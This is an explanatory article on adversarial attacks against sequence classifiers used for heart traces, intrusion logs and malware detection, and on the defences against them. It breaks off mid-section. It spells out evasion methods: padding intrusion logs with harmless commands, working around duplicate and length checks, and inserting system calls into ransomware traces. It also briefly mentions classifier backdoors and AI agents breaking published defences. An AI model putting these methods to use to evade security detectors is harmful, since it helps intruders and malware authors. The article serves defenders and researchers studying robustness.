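# Forged and perturbed sequence data: attacks on AI classifiers and the defences against them

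## How a sequence classifier works and how it is fooled

A sequence classifier is a trained model that assigns a label to an ordered series of numbers or events. Cardiologists use such models to find irregular rhythms in heart traces, security teams use them to detect intruders in activity logs and to tell malware from ordinary programs, and banks use them to flag suspicious runs of transactions. In all of these settings, somebody stands to gain from a wrong label and can sometimes alter the sequence before it reaches the model. An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered so that the model mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. The difference between the original sequence and the altered one, which can be very slight, is called the perturbation.

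According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that linear spam filters have adversarial examples, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks. Most of the theory since then comes from work on images. It also applies to sequences, with some complications, mainly in determining what an attacker can really change and how to measure the size of a change.

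An adversarial example changes the input at the time of use and leaves the model alone. Poisoning, which corrupts the training data, is a separate subject, and so are backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted such triggers in time series classifiers by training the classifiers further.

### Signals, events and the networks that process them

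A measured signal is a series of real numbers, usually taken at regular intervals, such as the voltage of a heart trace, the acceleration of a wrist or the power used by a house. A discrete event sequence is a list of items from a fixed vocabulary, such as the system calls a program makes to request services from its operating system. There is no event halfway between "open file" and "delete file", so designers first turn each event into numbers, commonly by giving every item in the vocabulary its own short vector, whose values are adjusted during training.

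An attacker can change every value in a signal slightly, but has to insert, delete or replace whole items in an event sequence. Often the attacker can only insert items, because deleting a step may break the program or intrusion that the sequence records.

Convolutional and recurrent neural networks do much of the classifying. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series. Each filter is a handful of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products, so the output is large wherever the series resembles the filter's pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a network with nine convolutional layers, whose filters are 8, 5 and 3 values long. After those layers, the network averages the result over time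 and converts the averages into one probability per label. A recurrent network takes the items one by one, updates a vector that summarises the sequence so far, and computes the label from the final vector. Changing an early item can therefore affect everything the network computes afterwards.

Both designs consist of arithmetic that an attacker can differentiate, so the attacker can calculate how a small increase in any input value would change the output. The standard attacks require only this calculation.

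### A worked example

Take the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each value of a series by a fixed weight, adds the products, and labels the series "faulty" if the total is negative and "sound" if it is positive. The series is (0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3) and the weights are (1, −1, 1, −1). The score is

0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.3

and the label is "faulty". Now give an attacker a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed in a stated measure of distance. Here no single value may move by more than 0.1. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. The series becomes (0.3, 0.0, 0.0, 0.2). Each of the four changes adds 0.1 to the score, which rises by 0.4 to +0.1, and the label flips to "sound".

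Random noise of the same size would rarely do this. If each of the four values moved up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the score would cross zero only when all four changes moved it toward zero, which happens one time in sixteen. The attack works because it chooses all the changes to move the score in that direction.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker who can change each of n values by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The possible shift grows with the length of the input, even when the limit on each change stays the same. In the example, the attacker needs to change each of the four steps by slightly more than 0.3/4 = 0.075. With 400 steps, weights of the same size and the same score of −0.3, any change above 0.00075 per step is enough.

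That calculation assumes that the original score stays the same as the series gets longer, but it may not. If the steps push the score up and down roughly at random, its typical size grows with the square root of n, so the change needed per step still shrinks, but more slowly. If every step pushes the same way, the score grows as fast as the largest change the attacker can make to it, and length gives no advantage. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues observed that networks trained on short series were harder to fool, which suggests that length does help the attacker in practice.

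Researchers disagree about how well the example explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an original input and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The example is therefore exact for a linear classifier but gives only an intuition for why many tiny changes add up in a deep network.

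### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, because the network has no single list of weights to follow. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a model with parameters θ assigns a low probability to the correct label y for the input x. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while the attacker changes x to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every value in the series, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.

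The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every value moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. For the four-step series above, the gradient has the same signs as the weights, so the formula gives the same altered series. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

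FGSM relies on a gradient calculated at the starting point, and in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step version, takes short steps and recalculates:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings the series back inside the budget after each step. When the budget is a limit of ε per value, the projection clips any value that has moved further than ε from the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is a pattern in experiments on two image collections, not a proof, but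 PGD became the standard test largely because of it.

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular label, such as "normal" for an intrusion, and lowers the loss for that label instead. With only two labels, the two goals are the same. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies.

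Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a method of defence. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels, and they wrote its objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed δ that most increases the loss on a given input. E is the average over the data, and the outer minimum represents the trainer, who chooses parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of examples, then updates the model on the perturbed examples. If the loss were small for every allowed perturbation, no attack within S could succeed. But PGD finds a strong perturbation without proving that it is the worst one, so the trained model does not have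 this guarantee.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attacker can alter each input within a set limit. Mądry and colleagues' best network had a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

### Attackers who know less

In their standard form, FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most query the model by submitting sequences and recording its answers. If the answers include a confidence score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each value up and down and recording how the score changes, though this takes many queries for long series. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a sequence that already gets the wrong label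 and move it towards the original while the label stays wrong. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Some attackers never need to query their target, because an adversarial example made against one model often fools another. This is called transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses full knowledge of that model to attack it, and sends the result to the target. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between the labels. Transfer between sequence classifiers is erratic. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, reports that attacks on wearable motion sensors transferred from one place on the body to another at rates from near 0% to over 80%, depending on the two places.

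A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools the model on many different inputs. An attacker cannot compute the gradient for a movement that has yet to happen, but can prepare a universal perturbation in advance and add it to a live signal as it arrives. The same survey cites a single pattern that fooled a radar-based human activity recognition system more than 95% of the time.

Criminals may not use white-box optimisation to fool a classifier. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had been uncertain about and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. White-box tests are still useful because defenders want to know the worst case.

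### From the numbers back to the real object

The gradient attacks change the numbers that the model receives, but an attacker usually has to change a program, a sensor reading or a payment instead. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the feature space, which contains the model's numerical inputs, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into numbers x = φ(z). The attacker can calculate a damaging x + δ and then find that no working program maps to it, or that nobody knows how to write one that does. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

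A real attack must meet four constraints. The attacker can use only the transformations available, such as adding API calls (a program's requests to other software) where removing them is impossible. The altered object must keep its function, so malware must still do its harm. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive ordinary preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out code that never runs. A piece of code that supplies one desired feature brings others with it, and these side effects may help or hurt the attack.

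Such constraints make the attack harder but still practical. Using a collection of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes to produce on average. They noted that a cap on the number of altered features matters less here than in image research. A malware author doesn't mind how much of the feature vector changes, as long as the program still runs and nobody notices.

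Sensor signals also have physical constraints. An accelerometer cannot produce readings outside its fixed measuring range. Real movement is continuous, whereas the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) tends to produce unnatural spikes. Readings from two sensors on the same wrist must also be consistent with the same movement.

### Why "small" is hard to define

A perturbation budget needs a measure of distance. Image research mostly uses point-by-point measures: the largest change to any one value, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, or the number of values that differ. These work fairly well for images, but order and shape often matter most in a sequence, and a slight delay can produce a very large point-by-point distance.

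The series (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) each contain one spike of height 1, and the spikes are one step apart. The differences between the series are 0, −1, 1 and 0, so the Euclidean distance between them is √2. The distance from either series to a flat line of zeros is only 1, so erasing the spike is a smaller change by this measure than moving it by one step.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures distance after stretching or compressing time. An alignment pairs every value in one series with at least one value in the other. It begins with the two first values, ends with the two last, and never runs backwards. Its cost is the sum of the differences between paired values, and the DTW distance is the cost of the cheapest alignment. A computer finds it by filling in a table:

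D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

DTW pairs the first two zeros of (0, 0, 1, 0) with the single leading zero of (0, 1, 0, 0), the spike with the spike, and the last zero with the two trailing zeros. Every pair matches, so the DTW distance is 0. The 2026 survey therefore describes DTW as a better fit for time series than point-by-point measures, and cites work in which attacks built on DTW were also harder to notice.

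But DTW can also miss differences that matter. It assigns a distance of 0 to (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), a short pulse and a long one. If the diagnosis depends on the length of the pulse, the two series have different true labels, so the second is not an adversarial example of the first. Some variants limit how far the alignment may stretch, but someone must still decide how much stretching is harmless.

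For events, the usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Suppose a log contains "login, open, read, close, logout" and an intruder adds a harmless command to make "login, list, open, read, close, logout". Compared position by position, the two sequences match only on the first item, because the insertion shifts everything after it by one. Their edit distance is 1. Replacing "read" with "delete" also gives an edit distance of 1, but it may make an innocent session destructive. Edit distance ignores what the changes mean, so an attack on events needs a separate check that the true label still holds.

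### Defences, and the attacks that adapt to them

Adversarial training is the best-tested family of defences. It takes extra computing time, usually lowers accuracy on clean sequences, and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Input cleaning passes the sequence through a filter meant to remove the perturbation before classification. Detection uses a separate test to reject suspicious inputs. An ensemble combines the answers of several models in the hope that one perturbation will not fool them all, but this is less likely to work because a perturbation made for one model can also fool others. A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated distance can alter the classification.

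Unless a defence has a certificate, the evidence for it is that attacks have failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Suppose a defender rounds or denoises the series with a function g before classifying it. If g has no usable gradient, ordinary PGD gets stuck and the defence looks strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an attack that runs the series through g as usual but calculates the gradient as though g did nothing. Because g changes its input only slightly, the gradient is a little wrong at each step but good enough over many. Against defences that add randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

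Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference in 2018. Seven depended on broken or hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the two that did not, kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a misleading test, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or an attack that still fails when there is no limit on how much it may change the input.

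In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, even though nearly all had come with adaptive tests. Often the original testers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, since each defence needed its own. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) showed in *AutoAdvExBench* that this was partly wrong. In their tests, AI agents working without help broke 37% of real published image defences and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. These results come from 2025 models, so they are better read as a lower bound on what later models can do.

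Sequence defences have been tested less against adaptive attacks. The 2026 survey reports that they lose 6 to 23% under such attacks, far less than the collapses in image research, but the difference may reflect the attackers' effort more than the strength of the defences. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) points out that any robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples.

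Certificates avoid this weakness, and the most widely applicable way to get one is randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results. For signals, the alteration is usually Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every value, and the output is the most frequent label. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change how often each label appears. If the most frequent label is assigned to a share p of the noisy copies, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and a share of 97.7%, the guaranteed radius is about 0.5. In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a finite number of copies and use a cautious lower limit.

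More noise widens the radius but makes the classifier less accurate. According to the survey, certified methods for time series lose 15 to 30% of clean accuracy. The guarantee also holds only for the distance measure used in the proof. The spike that moved by one step is √2, or about 1.41, away in Euclidean distance, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 does not cover it.

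## Intruder logs padded with harmless operations

When security equipment raises an alarm on a company network, an analyst has to decide whether the company needs to respond. A missed attack can do serious damage, but a needless response can mean isolating machines and rebuilding part of the network. In January 2019, Fujitsu Laboratories announced a model that makes this decision from logs of operations on the network. Fujitsu (2019) compared the model with a security expert on 12,000 items from about four months of data. The model's decisions matched the expert's about 95% of the time, and it missed no attack that needed a response. Fujitsu also ran it on STARDUST, a decoy network that lures real attackers, where it identified the cases that required action.

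The attackers on STARDUST were real, but Fujitsu did not report that any of them tried to fool the model. In October 2020, Fujitsu (2020) announced a defence against intruders who try to fool a model by mixing harmless operations with their malicious ones.

### How padding disguises an intrusion

An intruder who controls one computer may log in from it to another, copy malware across and run it. Administrators also log in remotely, copy files and run programs, often with the same operating system commands. The combination of steps is therefore a better sign of an intrusion than any single log entry. If the intruder also collects server logs and applies patches along the way, the record starts to look like maintenance.

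Here is an invented example. A very simple detector gives each line of a log a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the average is 0.5 or more. An intruder logs in (0.4), copies a malicious tool (0.8) and runs it (0.9). The average is 0.7, so the alarm goes off. On the next attempt, the intruder collects the server's logs twice between the other steps:

| Source | Destination | Account | Command | Argument | Score |
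|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-14 | SRV-02 | admin3 | log in | none | 0.4 |
| PC-14 | SRV-02 | admin3 | collect logs | system | 0.1 |
| PC-14 | SRV-02 | admin3 | copy file | tool.exe | 0.8 |
| PC-14 | SRV-02 | admin3 | collect logs | system | 0.1 |
| PC-14 | SRV-02 | admin3 | run | tool.exe | 0.9 |

The average falls to 0.46 and there is no alarm, although the tool has run just as before. Fujitsu's model is far more complicated than an average, but padding can defeat both in the same way, by outweighing the malicious lines with harmless ones.

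Every line in this log is true. The intruder did collect the logs, so measures against tampering with log files would not help.

### Why noise does not work on log lines

Adversarial training requires a large supply of disguised attacks with correct labels. For images, a program can make them by changing every pixel slightly, since a slightly brighter picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. A program cannot alter a log line this way, because changing the source, destination, account, command or arguments makes the line describe a different operation.

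If a program changed the destination in the example from SRV-02 to PC-14, the malware would never leave the first computer, and a log labelled "attack" might no longer show one. Fujitsu's developers pointed out that it is unclear which elements make a log characteristic of an attack, so altering some of them blindly can destroy what the model is supposed to learn. Adding noise to the model's numerical inputs instead raises the inverse feature-mapping problem, because there may be no real operation that matches the result.

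### Generating disguised attacks

Fujitsu's generator avoids the problem by adding harmless operations to an attack log and leaving the malicious ones unchanged. It starts with the log of a real or simulated attack and a collection of logs from harmless operations. It runs the harmless logs through the existing model and keeps those the model most readily classifies as harmless. It then combines these with the malicious log and labels the result an attack, which is still correct because every malicious operation remains.

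The invented detector shows why the selection step matters. Two lines that score 0.1 bring the three-line attack below the threshold, but with lines that score 0.3, the intruder needs four. Lines that score 0.5 never work, however many the intruder adds, because they cannot pull the average below 0.5.

The generator can also produce examples in bulk. Fifty malicious logs and 200 reassuring extracts give 10,000 combinations.

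Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks throughout training, but Fujitsu's generator selects its padding using the undefended model. The new model therefore learns to recognise padding that worked against the old one, which may not be the padding that would work best against the new one.

### Combining two models

*Enhanced Resistance to Evasion Attack of an Attack Detection Method* (2020) appears to be the technical paper behind the announcement, since it comes from the same symposium and describes the same kind of system and defence. Its researchers had already evaded a system that detects attacks inside an organisation's network. After ordinary adversarial training, the system caught only about half of their disguised attacks.

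Their improved defence uses two models. Fujitsu described one as accurate on the original data and the other as accurate on disguised attacks. According to the paper, the researchers trained one model on logs with duplicate commands left in and the other on logs with duplicates removed. Presumably the model trained without duplicates is meant for disguised attacks.

The table shows why removing duplicates might help. Without the second "collect logs" line, the average is 2.2/4 = 0.55, and the alarm goes off again. But repetition can also signal an attack, as when someone tries many passwords in a row, so a defender who always removed duplicates would lose information.

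The defence uses stacking, in which a further model learns from examples how much weight to give each model's answer. Fujitsu also gave this combining model the number of lines and the number of duplicate lines in each log. A long log with many repeats is more likely to contain padding, so the combining model can learn to rely more on the model trained for disguised attacks. For a short log without repeats, it can rely mainly on the original model, which keeps accuracy on ordinary cases from falling.

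### What the 88% figure measures

Fujitsu reported its main result using two different measures. It said in one place that the defence raised accuracy on simulated attacks to about 88% without lowering accuracy on the original test data, and in another that the defence prevented about 88% of misjudgments on the company's attack test data.

Suppose the undefended model misses 600 of 1,000 disguised attacks. If the defended model has an accuracy of 88%, it misses 120. If the defence instead prevents 88% of the misjudgments, the model misses 72, for an accuracy of 92.8%. The two readings agree only if the undefended model missed all 1,000. That is possible, since the developers may have tested only disguises that had already worked, but Fujitsu did not publish the undefended model's accuracy on these attacks. In the symposium paper, the detection rate rises from about 50% with ordinary adversarial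 training to about 90% with the new method. This fits the first reading better, because that reading makes 88% the share of attacks caught, which is close to the paper's 90%.

Fujitsu added that a simple rule, such as treating a particular combination of operations as an attack, could handle virtually all of the remaining cases. Because the developers found this rule by examining the attacks their system had missed, the near-perfect result is weak evidence that the rule would catch attacks they had not seen.

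The rule may also cause false alarms, but Fujitsu gave no figure for them. The 2019 comparison covered roughly 100 items a day. If nearly all of these were harmless and the rule wrongly flagged 2% of them, an analyst would have about two more cases to investigate each day.

The larger weakness is that Fujitsu made the test attacks itself. It described no method for making them other than its own generator, and it did not report an adaptive attack. The result is good evidence that the defence works against one kind of padding, but weak evidence that it would work against an intruder who knows how it operates, especially as Tramèr and colleagues broke even defences that had come with adaptive tests. Fujitsu also did not state a perturbation budget, such as a maximum number of added lines, so its 88% is hard to compare with robust accuracy figures from other work.

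### What an intruder could do about the line counts

The intruder's easiest response is to stop repeating lines. In the table, the intruder could replace the second "collect logs" with "list installed patches", which scores 0.2. The average becomes 0.48 and the log contains no duplicates, so removing duplicates changes nothing. The variety needed depends on what the system treats as a duplicate. If it compares whole lines, collecting a different set of logs each time would be enough. If it compares only commands, the intruder has to find other harmless commands that the model also gives low scores, and there may not be many.

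Length is harder to hide, because padding can only make a log longer. But the intruder could spread the work over two sessions. Monday's log would contain a login, the copied file and one harmless line, with an average of 0.43. Tuesday's would contain a login, the running of the tool and one harmless line, with an average of 0.47. Each log has three lines, the same as the original attack, and neither raises an alarm. This works only if the detector judges sessions separately, and the intruder risks discovery between sessions.

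The two counts probably make an attack harder without ruling it out. An intruder needs enough padding to fool the original model, but not so much that the combining step switches to the other model. An adaptive test would target the complete defence and search for padding in that range.

A defender could also choose a score that harmless lines cannot lower. If the invented detector used the highest score in the log instead of the average, the padded attack would still score 0.9, however many lines the intruder added. This would cause more false alarms, because administrators copy and run tools too. Fujitsu's simple rule might also resist padding if it looks for a combination of the intruder's own operations, which padding cannot remove. If it looks for particular padding commands instead, the intruder can use others.

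### Other log detectors

A later log detector, presented in *NLLog* (2026), has the same problem. It represents each session as an average of its contents, weighted by TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives more weight to terms that are frequent in one session but rare elsewhere. Its developers acknowledge that this design is inherently vulnerable to flooding with harmless entries. They also considered an attacker who corrupts the data used to calculate the weights, but judged padding at the time of use to be the stronger practical threat. Fixing the weights in advance, using data from a period known to be clean, reduces the risk of corrupted weights but does not reduce the risk of padding.

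The weighting does force an intruder to add more padding. If the lines about collecting logs are so common that each counts a quarter as much as a malicious line, the intruder in the invented example would need seven of them instead of two. Anyone who can run commands from a script could still add that many easily.

Many evaluations of log detectors leave out intruders. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares six detector configurations on HDFS and BGL, two widely used log collections. HDFS labels mark failures and BGL labels mark system alerts, so neither collection tests whether a detector can find a hidden intruder. The paper also assumes that the logs are trustworthy and leaves evasion and injected entries to future work. A high score on these collections therefore doesn't show that a detector can resist padding.

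*A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025), which is mainly about malware that pads its own program traces, cites two earlier attacks on log detectors. One, presented at a 2021 security conference, evades detection in real time, and the other is a black-box attack published in the journal *Information Sciences*.

### A test on malware traffic

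An attacker can alter network traffic more freely than a log. Malware often has to contact its operator for instructions, and security companies train models to recognise this command-and-control traffic. The attacker writes the software that sends the messages, so they can remove parts of the messages as well as add to them.

The best-known test is in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), or ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, developed the catalogue from a project with Microsoft. When the project launched, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) observed that attackers who steal a model tend to use it to evade the original. The team in the test also used a copy to evade the original, but built the copy itself instead of stealing one.

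PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, describes how a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded a detector of malware command-and-control traffic. The team obtained about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious HTTP packet headers, which are the lists of named fields that accompany web requests. It trained a substitute model on them that detected about 99% of malicious headers and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of harmless ones. The team then removed fields that command-and-control traffic does not usually need, such as the one that controls caching. The detector classified the altered packets as harmless with more than 80% confidence, although the substitute had been more than 99% confident that headers from known malware were malicious.

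This was an exercise by the company's own staff, and the record labels it as one. It shows that a simple method can evade a model with very high accuracy on clean data. The 80% is the model's confidence in its wrong answer, not an attack success rate, and the record does not give the share of altered packets that got through. It is unclear which model the team finally evaded. The summary in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a model built to resemble the production system, then mentions only that the team queried "the model" until the evasion worked. If "the model" was the substitute, the test did not show that the attack works on the real product.

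Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, has argued that a robust detector of command-and-control traffic needs countermeasures against such attacks. Those countermeasures need to be tested against realistic attackers. *DeepRed* (2025), a paper from a USENIX security conference, criticises earlier research on network intrusion detectors for making unrealistic assumptions about what attackers know and can do, and for concentrating on changes to traffic flows. It proposes simulated multi-stage attacks.

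None of these evasions took place in a real intrusion. MITRE notes that attackers commonly imitate normal traffic to avoid detection, but they can do that without knowing anything about the classifier. An intruder who runs a few maintenance commands out of caution may evade the classifier by accident, and the resulting log would look much like one from a deliberate attack on the classifier.

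## Malware that adds system calls to look harmless

Malware authors often compress or encrypt a program's file so that antivirus software cannot read its contents. Hiding what the program does is harder, because the program has to make API calls to named functions in the operating system to open a file, contact a server or start another program. A security company can run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that records these calls in order, and train a sequence classifier to recognise malware from the record. In response, the malware author can make the program issue extra calls that change nothing.

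### How a detector reads a program's calls

Some detectors count how often each call appears in the record, and others look for characteristic sequences, as *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) describes. *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (2025) lists further designs, including one that slides a filter over three consecutive calls and others that also read the calls' arguments, such as the name of the file to open. Many published attacks target recurrent networks, whose memory of earlier calls suits the task. Writing to a file, for example, is routine on its own but suspicious right after encryption.

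For *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues built a set of detectors that they reused in later work. They collected 500,000 Windows programs, half of them malware, and ran each for two minutes in a sandbox that recognises 314 types of call. The traces averaged about 100,000 calls, too many for a network to learn from at once, so the researchers cut each trace into windows of 140 calls. The detector classifies each window separately and labels the whole program malware if it finds a single malicious window. Their LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, classified 98.26% of the test programs correctly.

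The single-window rule defeats the simplest padding. Adding harmless calls to the end of a trace, however many, doesn't change the malicious window, so the attacker has to add calls inside every window that raises the alarm.

Here is an invented example. A very simple detector reads windows of four calls and labels a window malicious if it contains both "encrypt" and "delete". A piece of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money for the key, produces this trace:

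read, encrypt, write, delete

The detector catches it. The author then makes the program ask for the time after it encrypts the file. With a bar to mark the end of the first window, the trace becomes

read, encrypt, get time, write | delete

Neither window contains both calls, so there is no alarm, although the program has still encrypted the file and deleted the original.

In a recurrent network, an added call pushes later calls into the next window and also changes the network's memory, which affects how it processes every later call in the same window. The change to memory seems to matter more. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) found that a detector with windows of 100 calls was almost as accurate as one with windows of 140 (96.76% against 97.61%), so splitting a malicious passage between two windows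 should rarely be enough to hide it.

Removing the "encrypt" call would also prevent detection, but the program would no longer be ransomware. To remove a call safely, an attacker has to study the program by hand, and Rosenberg and colleagues noted that this does not scale to large numbers of programs. Adding calls is easier to automate, because almost every type of call has a form with no relevant effect. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded only two of the 314 types, both of which shut something down.

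The attacker still has reasons to add as few calls as possible. Each added call takes time, and slow ransomware gives the user a chance to switch off the computer. Other monitoring software may also flag a program that makes far more calls than usual.

### Attacks that train a copy of the detector

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, trained a neural network to add calls to a malware trace so that a second network, the detector, would classify it as harmless. After each call in the trace, this generator outputs either a call to insert or nothing. It trains against a substitute network, which learns to imitate the real detector's classifications.

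The difficulty is that a choice between calls has no gradient. During training, the generator therefore produces a weighted blend of all the possible calls, with most of the weight on one of them. A small change in the weights slightly changes the substitute's score, which gives the generator something to learn from. It learns to minimise

log(p) − γ·q

where p is the substitute's probability that the padded trace is malware, q is the average probability of inserting nothing, and γ controls how strongly the training discourages long padding. In the actual attack, the generator picks single calls.

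Hu and Tan tested six recurrent detectors, which had caught 91 to 94% of the malware in the test set. After the attack, a plain LSTM caught 12% and the other five caught between 0.5% and 3%. However, the experiment used only 180 programs, with 36 in the test set. About 25 of those would have been malware, so each program detected would add about 4 percentage points. The percentages must therefore count something smaller than whole programs, such as sections of a trace or repeated attempts. Hu and Tan also worked only with recorded traces. Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out that a generator that inserts calls freely could add one that ends the program before it finishes its work.

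Rosenberg and colleagues' 2017 attack also trains a substitute, but without a generator. The attacker starts with 70 traces, gets labels for them from the target detector, and trains the substitute on those labels. The attacker then makes an altered copy of each trace, shifted in the direction that most changes the substitute's output, and gets labels for the copies from the target too. The collection doubles in each round after the first, reaching 70 × 2⁵ = 2,240 traces by the sixth.

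To disguise a malicious window of calls, the attacker picks a random position and uses the substitute model's gradient to find the direction that would lower the malware score. This direction usually doesn't match any real call exactly, so the attacker inserts the closest one. The attacker repeats these steps until the target model labels the window harmless. This is essentially FGSM adapted to a fixed vocabulary.

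The attack made the LSTM miss 99.99% of the malware it had previously detected, and succeeded at least 93% of the time against every other neural network. Against three models that do not use neural networks, including logistic regression, the success rate was only about 70%. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the rate was lower because those models' decision boundaries differed more from the substitute model's.

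They also checked that the malware still worked. In all 18,000 altered programs, the original calls appeared in the original order and returned the same results. They tested the attack end to end on the WannaCry ransomware, which was absent from the training data. The altered version still encrypted files, and the LSTM labelled it harmless. That test covered only one program, and the 99.99% is a feature-space result because it comes from traces that the researchers edited directly.

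### Fewer queries and more padding

The substitute attack needed an average of 2,258 queries to the target detector. If the detector runs as a cloud service, the provider may charge for each query or block a customer who sends too many.

Rosenberg and colleagues' 2018 attack does not use a substitute model. A generator trained on harmless programs produces a realistic harmless sequence, and the attacker scatters calls from it through each malicious window. The attacker starts by adding up to 70 calls in a window of 140, then repeatedly removes half of the added calls while the detector still misses the malware. If the detector flags it again, the attacker puts some of the calls back. Halving reduces 64 added calls to one in six steps, compared with 63 steps if they were removed one at a time.

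This attack fooled the LSTM 88% of the time when the detector returned only a label, using an average of 143 queries. A variant that used the detector's confidence score succeeded 98% of the time. Padding with random calls instead reduced the label-only success rate to 42%. The attack saved queries, but the added calls amounted to 22% of the original trace, far more than in the gradient attack.

Both papers also tested detectors that combine the calls with text found in the program's file. Adding the text made the attacks less successful, but their success rates rose again when the attacker targeted the text too. In the 2017 paper, attacking only the calls succeeded 96% of the time against a detector that used only calls and 46% of the time against the combined detector. Attacking both the calls and the text raised the success rate against the combined detector to 82%. In the 2018 paper,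 the corresponding rates were 90%, 24% and 90%.

*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes a similar weakness in detectors that read a program's import list, which declares the functions the program may call. The attack can only add entries, and it makes each piece of malware look more like whichever of five categories of harmless software it already most resembles. Adding twenty entries cut the share of malware the detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. An import list has no order, so padding can evidently work by adding signs of harmlessness, without breaking up a suspicious sequence.

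### Real programs whose traces vary

A program rarely makes exactly the same calls twice. Network conditions and other running programs affect the trace, and some malware varies its behaviour on purpose. Suppose the invented ransomware runs again on a slow network and has to try three times to connect before it starts work:

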